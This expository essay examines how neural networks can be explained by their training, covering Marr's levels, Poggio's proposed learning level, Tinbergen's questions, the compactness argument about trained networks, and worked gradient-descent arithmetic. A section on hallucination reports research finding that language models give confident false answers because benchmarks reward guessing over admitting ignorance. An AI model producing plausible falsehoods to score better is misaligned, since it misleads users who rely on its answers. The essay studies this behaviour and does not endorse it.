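# Explaining neural networks by how they were trained: objectives, learning rules and architectures

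## Marr's three levels and the ingredients of training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the automatic procedure that sets them. A program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Networks trained this way label images, translate between languages and, in the case of large language models, write text and code. Nobody writes the finished weights by hand. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

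Researchers can explain what a trained network does in two ways. They can trace the computation inside it, or they can start from the training, which people specified, and work out what kind of network it was likely to produce. This report is about the second kind of explanation. Much of the vocabulary for it comes from the study of the brain, where the question of what counts as an explanation is older.

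### A cash register at three levels

The best-known answer to that question comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who moved to MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1970s to work on vision. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision* (1982), Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing device takes three levels of description, which he introduced using the example of a supermarket cash register.

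The computational level concerns what a device does and why that is the right thing for it to do. A cash register adds, and Marr derives this from what shoppers take for granted: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't change the bill, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. He calls it a theorem that these rules define addition, but they don't quite, because the cube root of the sum of the cubes of two prices also obeys all four. Ruling it out takes a further rule, such as that a penny more on one item adds a penny to the bill. The slip doesn't harm his argument, but a goal stated for a neural network also often leaves open more than one way of meeting it.

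The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it uses to add them. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as XXXVII, or as 100101 in binary. The choice matters because adding column by column is easy in decimal and binary but awkward in Roman numerals. In decimal, the usual algorithm adds 37 and 25 starting from the right. It adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 3, 2 and the carried 1 to get 6, so the answer is 62.

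The implementational level covers the physical parts. A child with a pencil may be running the same algorithm as either a mechanical register made of gears or an electronic one made of transistors. Marr also mentions an unbeatable tic-tac-toe computer built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, and some facts are explained mainly at one level. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb, for instance, is explained by the hardware. Marr gave priority to the top level because he thought trying to understand perception from neurons alone was like trying to understand bird flight from feathers alone. Marr (1976) had earlier listed four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, with a separate level for mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware.

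Marr's levels all describe a cash register that already exists. Even his "why" question is about why addition suits shopping, not how the machine came to add. This gap hardly matters for a cash register, because an engineer chose the algorithm and could explain the choice. But nobody chose the algorithm inside a trained network. Poggio, Marr's collaborator on the levels, called the absence of learning a "surprising omission" in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012).

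### What is inside a network

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. It takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. Units usually stand in layers, each of which takes its input from the layer before. In the notation of Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, one layer computes

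$$r^{(l)} = f\left(W^{(l)} r^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

where $r^{(l)}$ is the list of activations in layer $l$, $W^{(l)}$ is the grid of weights leading into it, $b^{(l)}$ is a list of constant offsets (the biases, which training also adjusts) and $f$ is the fixed function. Once training has ended, the weights stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change with every input.

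People can rarely interpret a single weight or activation, so researchers describe networks in larger pieces. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular pattern across many units. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

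"Feature" is used more loosely than this example suggests. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four uses of the word, from single neurons to the nodes of a circuit. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the tools that break activations down into features don't yield a unique breakdown. Any list of a network's features therefore depends partly on the tool used.

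### One step of training, by hand

The training recipe is everything that people fix before training and that shapes the result. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides it into architecture, data, task and learning rule, and counts the starting weights as part of the learning rule. Yang and Wang use three categories because they include the data in the "learning problem". There is some disagreement about whether data should count as an ingredient at all.

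A network with a single weight is enough to show the ingredients at work. It takes a number $x$ and predicts $wx$. There is one training example, the input $x = 2$ with the correct answer $y = 6$, so a weight of 3 would be perfect. Suppose that $w$ starts at 1. The prediction is then $1 \times 2 = 2$, which is 4 too low. Training needs a measure of how bad this is, and the usual choice is half the squared error:

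$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 6)^2 = 8$$

Next comes the gradient, the slope of $L$ as $w$ changes:

$$\frac{dL}{dw} = (wx - y)\,x = (-4)(2) = -8$$

A negative slope means that raising $w$ lowers the error. Gradient descent moves the weight against the slope, by a distance that depends on a preset number, the learning rate $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$ the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw} = 1 - 0.1 \times (-8) = 1.8$$

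The prediction is now 3.6 and $L$ has dropped from 8 to 2.88. A second step brings $w$ to 2.28. Each step removes 40% of the remaining gap, so $w$ is about 2.99 after ten steps.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | how the units connect and which operations they can perform | one weight, one multiplication, no bias, so only straight lines through zero |
| Objective (also loss or cost function) | the function that training drives up or down | half the squared error |
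| Learning rule | the procedure that changes the weights | gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 |
| Data | the examples | the pair (2, 6) |
| Initialisation | the weights before the first step | $w = 1$ |
| Seed | the number that fixes the random choices of a training run | it would fix the first $w$, if that were random |
| Checkpoint | a saved copy of the weights from some point during training | $w = 1.8$, for a copy saved after the first step |

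Small changes show how much each ingredient contributes. If we add a second example, with input 1 and answer 5, no single weight fits both. A weight of 3.4 minimizes the total squared error, while a weight of 3 minimizes the total absolute error. So if a network trained on these two examples ends up with a weight of 3.4 rather than 3, the objective alone can explain the difference. The learning rule can matter just as much. At a learning rate of 0.6, the weight in the original one-example network jumps from 1 to 5.8 on the first step and moves further from 3 with each later step.

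Real training runs usually use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small random batch of the data. The result therefore also depends on the order of the examples, which changes with the random seed. Starting from 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight is 2.12 after two steps if (2, 6) comes first and 2.04 if (1, 5) does.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, if we add a second weight so that the network predicts $(a + b)x$, and train it only on the pair (2, 6), every pair of weights that sums to 3 fits perfectly and scores the same on the objective. The slope of the objective is the same for $a$ as for $b$, so gradient descent always changes both weights by equal amounts. A run that starts from $a = 1, b = 0$ therefore ends at $a = 2, b = 1$, while one that starts from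 $a = 0, b = 1$ ends at $a = 1, b = 2$. The inductive bias here comes from the learning rule and the initialisation together.

Networks with many layers use the same kind of arithmetic. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Large language models have billions of weights, but Simon and colleagues stress that anyone running the training can record every weight, slope and error at each step. In their view, training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because any of it is hidden.

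### How a network works, and why training produced it

The finished one-weight network gets 6 from 2 by multiplying by 3. It multiplies by 3 because 3 minimises the squared error on the pair (2, 6), and gradient descent with a modest learning rate finds that minimum. If somebody had typed in the 3 by hand, the network would still get 6 by multiplying by 3, but the explanation from training would be false.

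An answer of the first kind is a mechanistic explanation, which accounts for a network's behaviour by the parts and operations inside it. The idea comes from the philosophy of science. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) takes its definition of a mechanism from William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen, who describe it as a structure that performs a function because of its parts, their operations and their organisation. An answer of the second kind is a genetic explanation, which accounts for the network by what produced it ("genetic" here refers to origin, not genes). According to Simon and colleagues, research on the insides of networks has mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, and less often explained how and why those mechanisms form.

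The words "how" and "why" only roughly separate the two kinds of explanation. Philosophers of mechanism speak of "explaining why by explaining how", a phrase that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts. The phrase is fair because the chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin does explain why the model answered "Austin", but it doesn't explain why training produced that chain.

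Marr's levels can be applied to either the training process or the trained network, so using them does not settle which one is being explained. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, describe an earlier attempt to apply them to a network that learned from rewards. It put the goal of maximising reward at the top level, the learning algorithm in the middle, and the architecture and other software choices at the bottom. All three levels concern the training process, and Davies and Khakzar note that this analysis is "orthogonal" to what the trained network represents or which algorithm it has learned. An "algorithmic explanation" of a network may therefore mean an account of its learning rule or of its circuits.

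The top level is similarly ambiguous, because the problem a model was trained on may differ from the problem it solves in use. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places a language model's training objective at this level, which is reasonable because the objective is the one thing about the model that people wrote down exactly. But a user may ask a model trained to predict the next word to count the letters in a list, and a computational theory of counting, in Marr's sense, would not mention next words.

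Hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods by language models, has an explanation of each kind, and the two have little in common. Lindsey and colleagues gave a mechanistic one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name unfamiliar to it, and it declined to answer. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user makes a request to the assistant. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for a known name suppress this group, and the model answers. When the researchers switched on the known-name features for Batkin, the model named a sport more or less at random. The same failure occurs without intervention. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, although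 the model lacked the fact. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) had also found that entity recognition is a key part of the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues' account is incomplete. They needed strong interventions to get these effects, and their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucination without examining a network's internals. They begin with pretraining, the stage in which a model fits the statistics of a very large body of text. They prove that producing valid statements is in a certain sense harder than telling valid statements from invalid ones: a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on that yes-or-no task. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model has little basis for predicting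 those it has hardly seen. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should be expected to get at least a fifth of the birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Later training could in principle correct this. But developers mostly tune and compare models on tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. The pretraining result is a theorem, and it is informative for models whose probabilities match the text reasonably well. The claim about tests is a plausible argument from incentives. Neither depends on the network's architecture.

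No one could have deduced from Kalai and colleagues' argument that Claude 3.5 Haiku would contain a default refusal that familiar names switch off, because a different mechanism could have met the same pressures. Someone who knew only the circuit could not estimate what share of birthdays a model will get wrong, or tell whether other companies' models have the same fault. The two explanations also suggest different remedies. Kalai and colleagues ask the designers of the main benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know", while Lindsey and colleagues got the model to decline the Karpathy question by suppressing the known-name features.

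## The proposal to add learning, development and evolution to the levels

Poggio's remark about the missing account of learning comes from a short memo of May 2012, thirty years after *Vision* appeared. In it Poggio kept Marr's three levels and put two more on top:

1. Evolution
2. Learning and development
3. Computation
4. Algorithms
5. Wetware, hardware, circuits and components

The two new levels concern origins: how a child comes to recognise objects, and how evolution came upon the child's way of learning.

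Poggio was revising his own work. By his account, the levels began with a 1976 paper on the fly's visual system, in which he and Werner Reichardt distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behaviour of the whole animal. That spring he and Marr talked at length about how to analyse complex systems, and Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation. They wrote up the result in 1977, and Marr based the passage in *Vision* on that paper. Poggio thinks Marr was right about computation, but he regrets the loss of his and Reichardt's argument that people must study a nervous system at every level at once, because findings at a higher level suggest which experiments to do at a lower one. Marr's book instead stressed how independent the levels are.

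Poggio suggests in the memo that a description of the learning algorithm and its prior assumptions could be called "deeper and more useful" than a description of what the system learns. He argues that people who know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects can build one that does so, even if they never find out which algorithm it uses. Similarly, people who knew how to evolve learning machines wouldn't need to understand each learning module.

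This is a good argument for "more useful", at least for engineers, but a weak one for "deeper", since people can improve something without understanding how it works. Farmers, for example, bred faster horses for centuries without knowing how a horse's leg works. Poggio partly concedes this. He reports that some researchers consider understanding at the level of learning a sufficient explanation by itself, and he calls this an oversimplification that is "not completely far off", but he says that full understanding requires all the levels.

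### Counting views of a dog

Poggio's worked example concerns the visual cortex, which processes images in a hierarchy of stages. The learning theory he knew gave no general reason for a learner to have many layers, so he looked for one in the number of examples a learner needs.

He began by estimating how many distinguishable images one object can produce within a visual field about 10 degrees wide, at a resolution of a few minutes of arc. Moving the object around the field gives more than 1,000 images. Turning it in depth multiplies the number by another 1,000, rotating it in the image plane by 10, and changing its size by 10:

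$$10^3 \times 10^3 \times 10 \times 10 = 10^8$$

People can probably tell apart only 100 to 1,000 kinds of dog. By this count, viewpoint accounts for far more of the variation in images of dogs than breed does. Poggio estimated that a simple learner might need about $10^8$ examples to pick out a particular face, whereas a learner whose internal representation stayed the same across viewpoints could do so with one.

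He inferred that the main function of the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, is to learn during development how images change with viewpoint, and to discount those changes in adult vision. This learning needs no labels, because an object that moves continuously remains the same object. The hierarchy would result from learning this way, stage by stage.

The two counts aren't quite comparable. Poggio counted views at a very fine grain but dogs only by kind, so two poodles in different postures count once. A finer count of dogs would narrow the gap, though the count of views might well remain larger. The inference from invariance to hierarchy is weaker. Poggio cites a proof that multilayer architectures can compute representations unaffected by affine transformations, which include shifts, stretches and rotations in the image plane. The proof doesn't show that a system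 learning to compute such representations must develop a hierarchy. Affine transformations also don't fully cover the rotation of a solid object in depth, which contributed a factor of 1,000 to the count of views.

Still, the example shows what an explanation at this level might look like. It derives a fact about structure from a fact about what is hard to learn, without tracing any circuits. It is also testable, because Poggio's theory implies that if connections strengthen between cells that are active together, the tuning of cells along the ventral stream should depend on the transformations the animal has seen.

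In the same memo Poggio dismissed deep learning networks, the many-layered networks behind today's AI, as "likely to be just a distraction". He was following Marr, who had written in 1975 that a neural-net theory has no value unless it is closely tied to known anatomy and makes unexpected predictions. Later in 2012 a deep network cut the error rate on ImageNet, a large image-labelling test, by a wide margin. In the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 229 Tomaso Poggio* (2026), Poggio said he had been sceptical of neural networks and had been wrong. He had worked with shallow networks, which by his account did as well as deep ones until about 2008, and had avoided backpropagation because he didn't believe a brain could do it.

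Poggio has been slower to change his mind about brains. In *From Marr's Vision to the Problem of Human Intelligence* (2021), he still called backpropagation "almost certainly" biologically implausible. By 2026 he thought neurons might carry out something like a general form of gradient descent, but said only experiments could settle the question.

His explanation of depth has also changed, and now relies on what he calls sparse compositionality, the idea that a complicated function can be built from simple ones that each depend on only a few variables. For a function of eight variables and an acceptable error of 10%, Poggio's rule of thumb is that the number of parameters needed can be as high as 10 to the power of the number of variables, here $10^8$. If the function is a tree of seven functions with two inputs each, each needs about $10^2$ parameters, or roughly 700 in all (ignoring how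 errors build up through the tree). Poggio says that every function a computer can compute efficiently breaks down in some way like this, so a deep network can approximate it without an astronomical number of parameters.

This argument applies well beyond vision. But it concerns what a deep network can represent, and Poggio also assumes that training finds the right weights. The two accounts of depth are compatible, and either might be true of the cortex, but showing that a structure would suit a learning problem doesn't establish that the problem produced the structure.

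### Row or column?

Poggio printed two objections from colleagues at the end of the memo. Keith Nishihara pointed out that learning has a computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms of its own. He drew it as a second column beside the thing learned:

| Level | Vision module | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Computational theory | for example, a theory of stereo vision or shape recognition | the mathematics of learning |
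| Algorithm | for example, a matching algorithm based on channels | particular learning algorithms |
| Mechanism | for example, filtering and correlation in the cortex | learning mechanisms in the cortex |

The one-weight network from the previous section fits this layout. Once trained, it triples its input with one multiplication on some chip. Its training reduces the squared error by gradient descent, on the same chip or another. A single row for learning would have to hold all three entries of the right-hand column, and Poggio's does. Under "learning" he discusses statistical theory, algorithms and the strengthening of synapses.

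*The New Associationism* (Rothschild, 2026) is an example from philosophy of work in the top right-hand cell. Rothschild asks what modern AI suggests about how people learn. He studies the learning problem and the abstract form of the procedure, leaving out units, connections and training algorithms, and he places this analysis on Marr's computational level. His main finding is that language models, image generators and game-playing programs all learn through supervised learning, in which a system corrects its outputs against target answers. The systems differ mainly in how much work it takes to obtain the targets. At one extreme, people label pictures by hand, and at the other, the learning process has to calculate the targets itself.

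Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has objected that supervised learning doesn't happen in nature, since squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild agrees that learning from ready-made labels doesn't happen in nature, but suggests that there may be natural ways of turning learning problems into supervised ones. He also admits that people can describe almost any learning problem as supervised in a trivial sense, but he finds it significant that so many turned out to be workable in that form. His analysis supports Nishihara, because it describes learning at the computational level without adding another. But it also describes learning as gradual, which is a fact about the procedure, and Marr would have placed that one level down.

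In the first part of his objection, Joel Leibo asks whether evolution is just another learning algorithm. If it is, the top two rows differ only in algorithm, and Marr already had a level for that. Some biology supports him. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) describes how developing brains produce too many synapses and then keep only some of them, a process of variation and selection within one lifetime. So the type of algorithm doesn't cleanly separate evolution from learning. They do differ in speed and in what they change. Evolution changes the learning system an animal is born with, and learning then changes that animal's neural connections. Learning therefore runs inside evolution, which is a real difference between them but not a difference of level in Marr's sense.

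Leibo also argues that nobody could give a complete description of a system "at" the learning level. Each of Marr's levels covers the whole cash register. Addition, the column method and the gears are three descriptions of the same thing happening at the same moment. But someone who knows only that a one-weight network learned by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 can't work out its output for an input of 5. The output is 15 if the network trained on the pair (2, 6) and 20 if it trained on (2, 8). Someone who also knew the data and the starting weight could find the output, but only by working through the training, which produces a finished network that people can then describe at Marr's levels.

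This is because the rows relate to one another in different ways. A cash register's gears carry out its algorithm, so the register stops adding if someone removes them. Training caused the network to multiply by 3 and then ended, so the network will go on multiplying by 3 even if someone deletes the training program.

Poggio replied that any complete list of levels is arbitrary and that taxonomies of intelligence involve "a certain degree of personal taste". He conceded that his friends' schemes might be logically better than his. He wanted a list that matched what scientists now count as understanding, a standard that changes over time. Biologists, for example, were once satisfied to identify the gene responsible for a disease, but now expect an account of the network of reactions the gene belongs to.

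This is a fair defence of adding learning to the agenda. The number of rows can also be a matter of taste, and even their order seems open. Poggio puts learning above computation, while Simon and colleagues compare the theory of training to physics and the study of a network's insides to biology, and most people would picture physics below biology. But whether an account of training shows which algorithm a network runs is not a matter of taste. Poggio's single stack makes it easy to think that an answer near the top could replace the ones below. Nishihara's columns are better on that point because they leave both sets of questions open.

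### Whether Marr's scheme is worth extending

Some neuroscientists would rather drop the levels than add to them. Pillow (2024), who once admired and taught the scheme, argues against it in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*. He thinks Marr gave too much weight to the computational level, and that working from the top down has succeeded mainly on easy problems. One such problem is locating a sound from the difference in its arrival times at the two ears. Lloyd Jeffress proposed an algorithm for this in 1948, long before anyone found evidence of suitable circuits. The top-down approach failed for object recognition, where Marr's own methods were a dead end and programs that learned from large datasets overtook them.

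Pillow says that this learning-based approach doesn't fit neatly into the three levels. He also points out that a network's architecture and learning rule are often fundamental to what it can compute, which makes it hard to separate the levels. He cites the many rival lists of levels as further evidence that the scheme is arbitrary. One of these is Poggio's, in which Pillow finds seven levels because he counts the contents of the bottom row separately.

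The recognition example counts against Marr's advice to begin with a theory of the problem more than against the levels themselves, since people can still ask what a finished recognition network computes, by what steps and on what hardware. But the levels leave out how engineers obtained the network. *Artifacts and levels of abstraction* (2022) takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that Marr's levels follow the steps of an engineering project, in which people decide what the machine should do, work out a method, then build it. With a trained network, people decide at least roughly what it should do and provide the hardware, but training produces most of the method. If the levels were modelled on engineers who choose their own algorithms, that may explain why they leave out training.

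Pillow's article was half of a printed debate in which Máté Lengyel argued for the levels. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* calls Marr's framework an "invaluable beacon" and reports widespread, though not universal, agreement on its value. Some philosophers take a position in between and treat levels as different simplifications of one integrated mechanism, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Poggio has moved some way towards the critics, and wrote in 2021 that he doesn't believe the framework "strictly applies to the brain". People who study language models seem more comfortable with it. Ku and colleagues organise a toolkit around the three levels. When they discuss going beyond Marr, they mention proposals to split the algorithmic level or make its boundaries less sharp, but none to add learning.

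### How and why in biology

Biologists have had a similar argument for decades, mostly without calling the alternatives levels. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1961) separated proximate causes from ultimate ones. *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) explains the distinction with Mayr's example of bird migration. Proximate causes explain how birds migrate, such as how they time the journey and find their way. Ultimate causes explain why birds migrate at all, in terms of the advantage that migration gave their ancestors. Mayr thought that many heated disputes would have ended sooner if the two sides had noticed that they were discussing different causes.

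Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes sounds much like the difference between mechanistic and genetic explanation, but he divided the causes differently. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology* quotes a later passage in which he counts an individual's development among the proximate causes and reserves the ultimate ones largely for natural selection. If training is the network's development, then training and circuits are both proximate causes, and the ultimate causes are whatever led developers to choose the training recipe. Comparing training with evolution instead, as the machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra has done, makes it an ultimate cause. Mayr's distinction doesn't help us choose between these comparisons.

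According to Laland and colleagues, Mayr's distinction works for migration because birds don't alter the seasons to which they are adapting. It works less well for the peacock's tail, which evolved in response to peahens' preferences while those preferences were evolving in response to tails. Training a network on a fixed set of pictures resembles migration, since the network doesn't change the pictures. Training a program to play a game against itself resembles the evolution of the peacock's tail, because the program's current habits determine which positions it sees next. Explaining why it learned what it did therefore requires some account of how it was playing at the time. The distinction can also lead researchers to wrongly dismiss a subject as irrelevant. Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, think it still has value, but say that it led many biologists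 to believe that development had no bearing on evolution.

Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, treated development as a separate question. According to *Intelligence as Computation* (2024), he proposed in 1963 that fully understanding a behaviour requires knowing its causation, its ontogeny (how it develops in the individual), its evolution and its survival value. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts these questions to AI. In its version, the mechanism is whatever inside the machine causes the behaviour, evolution concerns the incentives that shaped the dominant models, and function means the machine's purpose or consequences.

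The two explanations of hallucination from the previous section provide a test of how well this works:

| Question | About an animal | About a language model's false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What in the animal produces the behaviour? | Features for a familiar name suppress the "can't answer" features |
| Development | How did this individual come to behave this way? | Pretraining gave the model little basis for facts that appear only once in the text |
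| Evolution | How did the species come to behave this way? | Developers tune and compare models on tests that reward guessing |
| Function | What good does the behaviour do? | A guess may score a point, while "I don't know" never does |

The account by Kalai and colleagues answers three of Tinbergen's questions, although it looked like a single genetic explanation. Separating the answers is useful because their theorem supports only the one about development.

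Tinbergen's questions suit trained networks better than two extra levels do. Leibo's complaint about completeness doesn't apply to them, because nobody expects an account of how a gull grew up to describe the gull fully. The questions also don't need to be ordered from top to bottom. But Marr's levels are still needed, because a question about a cash register's mechanism could reasonably be answered with either the column method of addition or the gears, and the levels distinguish the two. Likewise, an answer about development might be an objective, a learning rule or the physical process that carries out the rule. Tinbergen's questions can therefore label Nishihara's columns, with Marr's levels as the rows.

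Function is the hardest of the four to apply to neural networks. In animals, natural selection ties what a behaviour is good for to the reason it spread. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) draws a similar link for networks. It includes the languages, computer code and mathematics that a network was trained to approximate in the computational-level explanation of the network's behaviour. This works when the network is doing what it was trained to do, but a false answer that serves a language model's training objective may not help the model's developer or its user.

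## The argument that only the training recipe can be stated briefly

Poggio thought that people who can make a machine learn may not need to know which algorithm it ends up using. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) gave a reason to think that such people may never find out. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students on deep learning courses come to understand those lines. Training then produces millions of weights. Anyone with the network can inspect them all, but Lillicrap and Kording knew nobody who felt they grasped how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

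Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. The code that trains a network is compact.
3. What a network learns comes from the world, which has no compact description, so the trained network has none either.
4. Therefore, people understand networks best through the objective, learning rule and architecture that produced them.

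Lillicrap and Kording hold the first premise less firmly than this list suggests. They write that compactness has been necessary "at least so far", and allow that people may learn to reason about systems that aren't compact. But they set a high standard for a description of a trained network. A good one would work like a programming language in which people could write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training a network.

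### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but according to Lillicrap and Kording, a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows such a list for Go, which has more than $10^{10^{48}}$ possible games. Even if a game had only 800 moves, with 100 reasonable options for each, there would be $100^{800} = 10^{1600}$ games. They point out that a piece of knowledge that rules out half of these games is almost useless. They suppose that good play takes a huge number of rules, and that a player who had learned any small number of them would still have a lot to gain from the rest.

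The number of possible games is weak evidence that Go strategy has no compact description. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With three heaps of 1,000 counters there are more than $10^{1600}$ possible games, but the winning strategy is simply to leave heaps whose sizes, written in binary, have an even number of 1s in every column. Lillicrap and Kording's better evidence is the long and largely unsuccessful effort to distil Go into instruction books, though this shows only that nobody has found a compact description.

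Their evidence about image recognition comes from attempts to shrink networks. By 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). At four bytes each, that is 400 kilobytes, about the size of the text of a 70,000-word novel. Nobody could understand the compressed networks either, and researchers had not managed to make even the much simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits easy for people to follow.

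Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network can't be described briefly because the world it has learned about is complex. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. Nobody could work out these facts from a general principle. People can recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object and know many such facts about each, and a system that matches them has to store that knowledge. Short models do well where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

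### How long the recipe is

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written $K$, is a standard mathematical measure of how briefly the object can be described. It is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the object and stops. A string of a million zeros has a low $K$ because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a $K$ of about a million bits, because they contain no pattern that would allow a shorter program.

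Anyone who has the training code, the data and the seed can rerun the training and get the same weights, as long as the computer does its arithmetic in exactly the same way. This puts an upper limit on the complexity of the weights:

$$K(\text{weights}) \le K(\text{code}) + K(\text{data}) + K(\text{seed}) + c$$

Here $c$ is a constant that covers the instructions for combining the pieces. The code contains the objective, learning rule and architecture.

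AlexNet, the deep network that cut the error rate on ImageNet in 2012, shows which of these terms matters most. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, who built it, reported 60 million parameters and about 1.2 million training images, scaled to 256 by 256 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, these images take up about 236 gigabytes. The original photo files are smaller because they are compressed.

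| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Training code (100 lines of 80 characters) | 8 kilobytes |
| Seed | a few bytes |
| Weights (60 million at 4 bytes each) | 240 megabytes |
| Training photographs, as compressed files | 140 gigabytes |

The recipe with its data is therefore roughly 600 times as long as the weights. As a limit on $K(\text{weights})$ it is useless, because a program that simply lists the weights is far shorter. The recipe is short only for someone who already has the photographs. For that person, 8 kilobytes of code can stand in for 240 megabytes of weights, a saving by a factor of 30,000. (The 100 lines also rely on much longer software libraries, but the same libraries serve for many other networks.)

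Lillicrap and Kording make a similar estimate for the brain. Human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and they add that much of it is redundant or codes for nothing. They hope biologists can understand this inherited information, which sets up the brain's anatomy and learning rules, even if nobody can summarise what a brain has learned.

The short recipe describes its data only loosely, as "a million labelled photographs". That may be enough, since another million labelled pictures of the same kinds of object would probably produce a network about as good, though its weights would be different. But if a loose description of the data is acceptable, it is hard to see why a loose description of the trained network shouldn't be.

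Lillicrap and Kording also suggest looking for a proof that people can't understand such networks. Kolmogorov complexity is unlikely to supply one. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms can't prove that any particular object's $K$ exceeds a certain limit, which depends on the axioms. For the usual axioms of mathematics, that limit is tiny compared with 240 megabytes. Researchers can prove that a network has a shorter description by compressing it, but a failed attempt doesn't rule one out.

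### Whether data are an ingredient

In the same year, Blake Richards, Lillicrap, Kording and many colleagues set out a wider programme in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience*. They named three components, the objective, the learning rule and the architecture, because these are what people design when they build a network. The components make sense only in relation to the tasks an animal or machine has to do well, and the environment determines those tasks.

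This division is natural in neuroscience, because nobody designs an animal's environment, but it suits machine learning less well, because people chose and labelled the pictures in ImageNet. Simon and colleagues list data as one of four components, and they give a further reason to include it by citing a theorem that no single learning strategy can generalise well on arbitrary data. So if a recipe works on photographs, part of the explanation must be some property of photographs.

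A 2017 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues also shows how much training depends on data, as Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Zhang and colleagues altered how well the labels on the training images matched the pictures, which changed both how fast the network learned and how well it did on new images. The objective, learning rule and architecture could not explain the difference, because they stayed the same.

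Simon and colleagues are also more hopeful that people will find short descriptions of data. Many kinds of image and sound share statistical patterns. Word frequencies in many languages follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Models often seem to learn from a small set of such statistics, though nobody can yet say which ones in general. If researchers could identify them, a brief summary of the data might explain much of what a network learns, even though it could not reproduce the photographs themselves. The world's incompressibility would then matter less than Lillicrap and Kording suppose. Simon and colleagues admit, however, that data have so far "defied simple characterization".

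### A short program that someone has to run

In one of Lillicrap and Kording's examples, the whole recipe is short, even with the data included. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind described in 2017, learned Go by playing against itself, so its training data came from its own code and the rules of the game, which fit on a page. On a computer that repeated its arithmetic exactly, a fairly short program could rerun the training and print the weights. The weights would then have a low $K$, so the third premise fails for this network if a compact description just means a short program. But someone who had that program still wouldn't know why the network chooses one move over another.

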